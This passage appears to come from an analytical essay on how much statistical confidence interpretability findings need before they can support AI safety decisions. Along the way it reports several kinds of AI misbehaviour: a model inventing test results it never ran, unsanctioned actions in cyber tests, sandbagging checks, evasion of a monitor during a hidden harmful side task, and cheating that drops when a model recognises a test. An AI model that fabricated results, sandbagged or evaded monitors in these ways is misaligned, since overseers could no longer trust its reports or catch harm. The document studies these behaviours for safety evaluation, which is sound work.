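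In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no tools for running code. The NLA's explanations at those words described an invented experiment. The lack of tools shows that the result was false, but only the NLA supports the claim that the model knew it was false.

The analysis used one interpretability method, and Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with a second method or an uncertainty for the findings. The behavioural scores in the same card are averages over about 4,100 investigations per model and have 95% confidence intervals. Anthropic ran the NLA on transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations it presents come from an early version of the model. The results can help explain known misbehaviour, but they are weak evidence about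 misbehaviour that the monitoring missed or about the version Anthropic released.

Anthropic concludes that none of the findings indicates a significant misalignment concern, but it raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one evaluation in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic therefore changed the rating because of behavioural evidence. These cards come from one developer, so they don't show how common the practice is.

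Interpretability can also provide evidence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence, which also include test results, expert judgement and data from real use.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) know of no standard guidelines for how developers should assess confidence in a frontier AI safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, they worked through a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. For 95% confidence in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If one component rested on an interpretability finding with 90% confidence, confidence in the overall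 claim would fall to about 86%.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that using several different arguments for the same claim might help. Suppose two arguments each have an 8% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, both arguments are wrong 0.64% of the time, which leaves more than 99.3% confidence in the component. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both arguments are wrong 4.3% of the time, which is too often.

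### The cut-offs on offer

J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known cut-offs for kappa in 1977 and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha originated in a policy for a 1969 study of violence on television. Terry Koo and Mae Li published cut-offs for the intraclass correlation (ICC) in 2016, as a rule of thumb for clinical researchers. They apply labels such as "moderate" and "excellent" to the confidence interval, so an ICC of 0.92 with an interval from 0.70 to 0.98 is rated moderate to excellent.

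Researchers have also proposed two cut-offs for circuits, both using the Jaccard index. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* suggests a minimum for repeated searches with the same method, and Mechanistic Validity suggests one for searches with different methods.

| Source | Cut-off | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa above 0.60 is "substantial", above 0.80 "almost perfect" | Arbitrary, by their own account |
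| Krippendorff | Alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions | Convention, with stricter limits advised when errors are costly |
| Koo and Li | ICC below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent | Rule of thumb |
| Méloux and colleagues | Average Jaccard index above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples | Tentative suggestion |
| Mechanistic Validity | Jaccard index of at least 0.5 between methods from different families, for circuits of up to 20 components | Project's own pass mark |

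The two circuit cut-offs apply to different kinds of agreement. An index of 0.8 across bootstrap samples shows that a method finds much the same circuit when the prompts change. Méloux and colleagues found an average of 0.56 in their experiments, so most circuits would need a warning under their own suggestion. An index of 0.5 between methods shows that a finding doesn't depend entirely on one technique. A lower cut-off makes sense here because the sampling noise of both methods reduces the overlap.

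For two circuits of 20 components each, an index of 0.8 requires 18 shared components and 0.5 requires 14. Neither cut-off corrects for chance. Two random sets of 20 attention heads from GPT-2 small's 144 would share about three, so 14 would be far more than expected by chance. In a network with only 30 components, two random sets of 20 would share about 13, and many random pairs would pass the 0.5 cut-off.

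None of these numbers is based on how much harm a wrong safety decision would do. A higher score can also mean less safety, because methods that make the same errors agree more. Suppose two deception probes each miss 5% of deceptive conversations, and a developer investigates every conversation that either probe flags. The developer will miss 0.25% of the deceptive ones if the probes' errors are independent, but 5% if the errors are identical, which would make kappa a perfect 1.

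### Tiers of evidence

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* uses tiers instead of a single score because a number such as 0.73 would imply more precision than the evidence supports. Each tier includes the requirements of the tiers below it and adds more.

| Tier | Main additional evidence |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined mechanism, a testable prediction and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour more than disrupting a random set of the same size |
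| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is sufficient for the behaviour, affects unrelated behaviours much less, and gives reliable measurements |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism appears in new kinds of prompts or another model size |
| Validated (within scope) | Researchers know what every component does and have confirmed a new quantitative prediction |

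A probe with 90% accuracy but no intervention stays in the lowest tier. *Verdicts* places most published circuits one tier higher and gives a toy network trained on modular addition as an example of the highest tier. Two other verdicts are outside this sequence. "Underdetermined" means that the evidence fits several explanations about equally well, and "disconfirmed" means that it contradicts the claim.

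The weakest kind of evidence limits the verdict. If the measurements are unreliable, the claim stays at "proposed" however strong the other results are. This rule makes sense for safety claims because an average could hide the one gap that matters. Verdicts can also fall. For example, the best-known indirect object identification (IOI) circuit reproduced much less of the model's behaviour when researchers changed how they replaced the activations outside it.

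The tiers are suited to claims that a mechanism exists. They are harder to apply to claims that a mechanism is absent, because researchers can't disrupt a mechanism they haven't found. The framework also doesn't specify which tier a given decision needs.

### Starting from the consequences

Clinical measurement has a way to tie the limit to the decision. Bland and Altman leave the largest acceptable difference between two methods to clinical judgement, and in a later paper they advise setting it before the comparison. Readings from the two breathing meters in their 1986 study could differ by more than 50 litres per minute, so the meters are not interchangeable if a difference of that size could change a patient's treatment.

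Suppose an AI developer will withhold a model if it tries to deceive users in more than 2% of test conversations. Two methods each estimate this percentage. To allow for error, the developer clears a model only if the estimate it uses is below 1%. Metrologists call the gap between 1% and 2% a guard band. If the two estimates never differ by more than 1 percentage point, the developer will never clear a model based on one estimate when the other is above 2%. The largest tolerable disagreement is therefore 1 point.

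For example, the second method might read 0.1 points higher on average across 40 models, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for the differences. The limits of agreement would then run from about −0.7 to 0.9 points, which is inside the guard band. But the upper limit is an estimate, and its 95% interval extends to 1.1, which is outside the band, so 40 models are not enough. With the same mean and standard deviation from 160 models, the interval would end just below 1 and the methods would pass.

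For a yes-or-no decision, the developer can start from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $L$ be the harm from releasing a deceptive model, $B$ the loss from withholding an honest one, and $p$ the probability that a model the tests have cleared is deceptive. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost only if

$$pL < (1-p)B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If the harm would be 1,000 times the loss, $p$ has to be below about 0.1%. Both the harm and the loss are hard to estimate, but a developer who releases a model has implicitly accepted some ratio between them, and writing that ratio down allows other people to challenge it.

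### A standard in five steps

A developer can apply this approach to an interpretability finding in five steps. The developer should plan the response to a failure from the start, since it is tempting to excuse an inconvenient result afterwards.

| Step | What to report | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the measurand | The model version, the inputs, the method's settings and the largest tolerable disagreement | Rewrite the claim, because nobody can test it |
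| Show repeatability | Results with fresh samples and new seeds | Collect more data or describe the finding as unstable |
| Test agreement | A suitable statistic and its confidence interval | Report the disagreement and look for its cause |
| Show that errors are independent | How often the methods fail on the same reference cases | Treat the methods as one source of evidence |
| Check reference cases | Miss and false-alarm rates with intervals, and results from null controls | Stop using the method to support this claim |

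For kappa and similar statistics, the lower end of the confidence interval should exceed the required minimum. Suppose the minimum for kappa is 0.75 and both answers are equally common. A kappa of 0.85 from 50 cases fails because its interval starts at about 0.70, while a kappa of 0.80 from 1,000 cases passes because its interval starts at about 0.76. This rule rewards developers for collecting more cases and makes them less likely to pass by luck than a rule based on the estimate alone.

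Independence requires evidence too. In *Verdict Tier 4*, a claim loses its "triangulated" status if the methods turn out to share a hidden assumption.

Not every claim needs all five steps. How many it needs depends on what someone will do with it.

### A research hypothesis

Suppose a researcher proposes that 15 attention heads carry out indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. If the claim is wrong, other researchers may waste some time, but no one releases a model because of it. A clear definition and a repeatability test are enough for publication if the researcher calls the claim a hypothesis.

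The tentative Jaccard cut-off of 0.8 is useful here because a result that falls below it receives only a warning. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to vary the settings and disclose when a circuit appears only under particular settings. A second method would strengthen the claim, but requiring one for every early result would delay the work that shows which results deserve further tests.

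If the second method selects different heads, the researcher should publish both lists. Reporting only the preferred method's list would hide the disagreement, which is the most useful result. Mechanistic Validity treats such disagreement as a finding in itself and recommends explaining its possible causes.

### A report that a harmful mechanism is present

A claim that a model knowingly invents test results could lead a developer to retrain it or delay its release. Acting on a false claim would waste that effort, while ignoring a true one would leave users with a model that misleads them. A developer can therefore start an investigation on weaker evidence than it would need to state the mechanism as fact.

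In the browser-game example, the measurand might be the percentage of invented results for which the NLA describes the model as knowing that it ran no test. Testing repeatability would require several runs on reworded requests. For a null control, the developer could give the model working code tools and apply the NLA to honest reports of real tests. If the NLA's explanations still described invented experiments, they would be poor evidence that the model knows when it has run no test.

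Suppose the NLA gives such an explanation for 90% of results that the model knowingly invents and for 5% of other results. Researchers would have to measure these rates on cases where they had established by other means what the model knew. Such an explanation is then 18 times as likely when the model knowingly invented the result as when it did not. If the developer initially puts the chance that the model knowingly invented a result at 10%, the explanation raises it to 67%. That is enough to justify an investigation but not a firm conclusion.

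A second method with independent errors could add strong evidence. If its positive reading is nine times as likely when the model has the knowledge in question as when it doesn't, that reading raises the probability that the model has the knowledge from 67% to about 95%. If the second method is another NLA trained on the same data, its errors may be nearly identical to the first's, and the probability could stay close to 67%.

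The developer should also test whether changing the proposed mechanism changes the behaviour. If suppressing it stops the false reports but leaves honest ones intact, the claim could reach "mechanistically supported". A triangulated claim would need agreement between methods that are likely to fail in different ways. *Verdict Tier 4* gives the example of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Evidence for them comes from attention patterns, the model's weights, changes during training and disruption experiments. The circuits found by a manual search and by ACDC also overlap, with a Jaccard index of 0.72.

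Disagreement shouldn't automatically cancel a warning. If one method finds a harmful mechanism and another doesn't, the second may be less sensitive. Tests on weak planted mechanisms would show whether the second method could have found this one.

### An absence claim that justifies release

The strictest requirements apply when a developer cites a low reading as evidence that a model is safe to release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to safety cases that call a system safe because the developer couldn't find problems at deployment. They note that in aerospace, the safety argument rests on engineering decisions throughout development, and testing is only one part of it.

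A failure to find something is informative only if the method would probably have found it. To estimate this, the developer needs cases with a planted hidden aim or deceptive state. Suppose a method detects all of $n$ independent planted cases. If its true miss rate is $m$, the probability of this result is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

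$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses in 300 cases, the miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, which sets the bound at about 3 divided by the number of cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One miss raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

The bound applies only to cases of the kind the developer planted. If all 300 models learned to lie when they saw a particular phrase, the bound doesn't cover models that began to deceive without anyone planning it. A method could detect all 300 liars and still be unable to recognise fanatics.

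The cases also have to be independent, and ten conversations with one planted model may all succeed or fail together. Suppose the 300 cases are ten conversations with each of 30 models, and results within a model correlate at 0.5. They are equivalent to 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55 independent cases, and the bound rises to roughly 5.5%. Even that bound may be too low if the developer made all 30 models with the same training recipe.

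Anthropic had a model grade 300 randomly chosen transcripts from Mythos 5.1's cyber evaluations for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on a test. None got a grade above 1 out of 10. By the rule of three, fewer than about 1% of all such transcripts would get a higher grade. This doesn't limit how often the grader misses sandbagging, because none of the sampled transcripts were known to show it.

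The number of planted cases should follow from the consequences. If $\pi$ is the percentage of models that are deceptive before testing, written as a fraction, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the release rule above requires

$$m < \frac{B}{L}\cdot\frac{(1-\pi)(1-f)}{\pi}$$

If 5% of models are deceptive, the false-alarm rate is 10% and the harm is 1,000 times the loss, the miss rate has to be below 1.7%. Showing this takes about 175 independent cases without a miss. If the harm is 10,000 times the loss, it takes about 1,750.

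A second method can reduce the number of missed models, but the developer has to measure how often both methods miss the same model. Showing directly that this joint miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a joint miss.

Finally, the developer has to repeat the tests on the version it will release, since further training can change the results.

Current evidence falls well short of these requirements, and an absence claim based only on interpretability shouldn't justify releasing a model that could do catastrophic harm. The developer can still use the reading as supporting evidence, or limit what the model can do. The developer can also argue that safeguards would prevent harm even from a model capable of causing it, which Barrett and colleagues call a control argument.

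Those safeguards need reference cases too. In SHADE-Arena, a test that tells a model to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and about 25% when the monitor couldn't. These figures are deliberately pessimistic because Anthropic reports results for the most successful prompts it found, but they show that monitors can miss harmful behaviour that is visible to them.

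### Objections

No cut-off for kappa or the Jaccard index suits every model and use, and the five steps don't supply a universal one either. They require a developer to choose a limit and explain it. The result can depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. For example, if 1% of models are deceptive instead of 5%, the calculation above requires about 33 planted cases instead of 175. A developer should therefore publish the result for several plausible values, and an outside body should help decide which values are plausible. Barrett and colleagues point out that standards for cars and aircraft software already match the amount of safety work to the level of risk, but that frontier AI has no equivalent.

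Developers can also game an agreement threshold. They could compare two methods that share the same errors, enlarge the circuits until they overlap, or test ten pairs of methods and publish only the pair that agrees most. They could also train a model so that its explanations agree. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

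Registering the methods and limits in advance would prevent some of this. Outsiders could also build the reference cases and keep some of them secret until the test, but this would require more access than reviewers sometimes get. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the independent evaluator METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future.

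A stronger objection is that behavioural tests matter more. A model harms users through what it does, whatever its activations look like, and Anthropic raised its risk rating because of behaviour in cybersecurity tests. A developer with a limited budget might prevent more harm by running more realistic tests than by comparing probes.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task that tempted models to cheat and added one line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a good score on a test that models recognise could be weak evidence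 of how they behave elsewhere.

Interpretability can help detect this problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The awareness could make the model more careful, or lead it to take a forbidden action because it thinks the consequences aren't real. To measure the effect, developers need behavioural experiments like peralice's. They also need to check the 43% against a second method before relying on the rise.

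Delay also causes losses. While a developer is still building reference cases, a useful model could have been helping patients or fixing security flaws, and a less careful competitor might release its own model first. The calculation already counts these losses in $B$, the loss from withholding an honest model. If they are large compared with the possible harm, fewer planted cases are enough.

Developers can also do much of the work before a model is finished. According to *Section 4a*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before it made Mythos Preview available for internal use. Nobody could build hundreds of planted models in a day, but a developer could prepare the training recipes and null controls in advance and apply them to early versions. The developer would then have to repeat enough tests on the final version to show that the miss rate hadn't changed.
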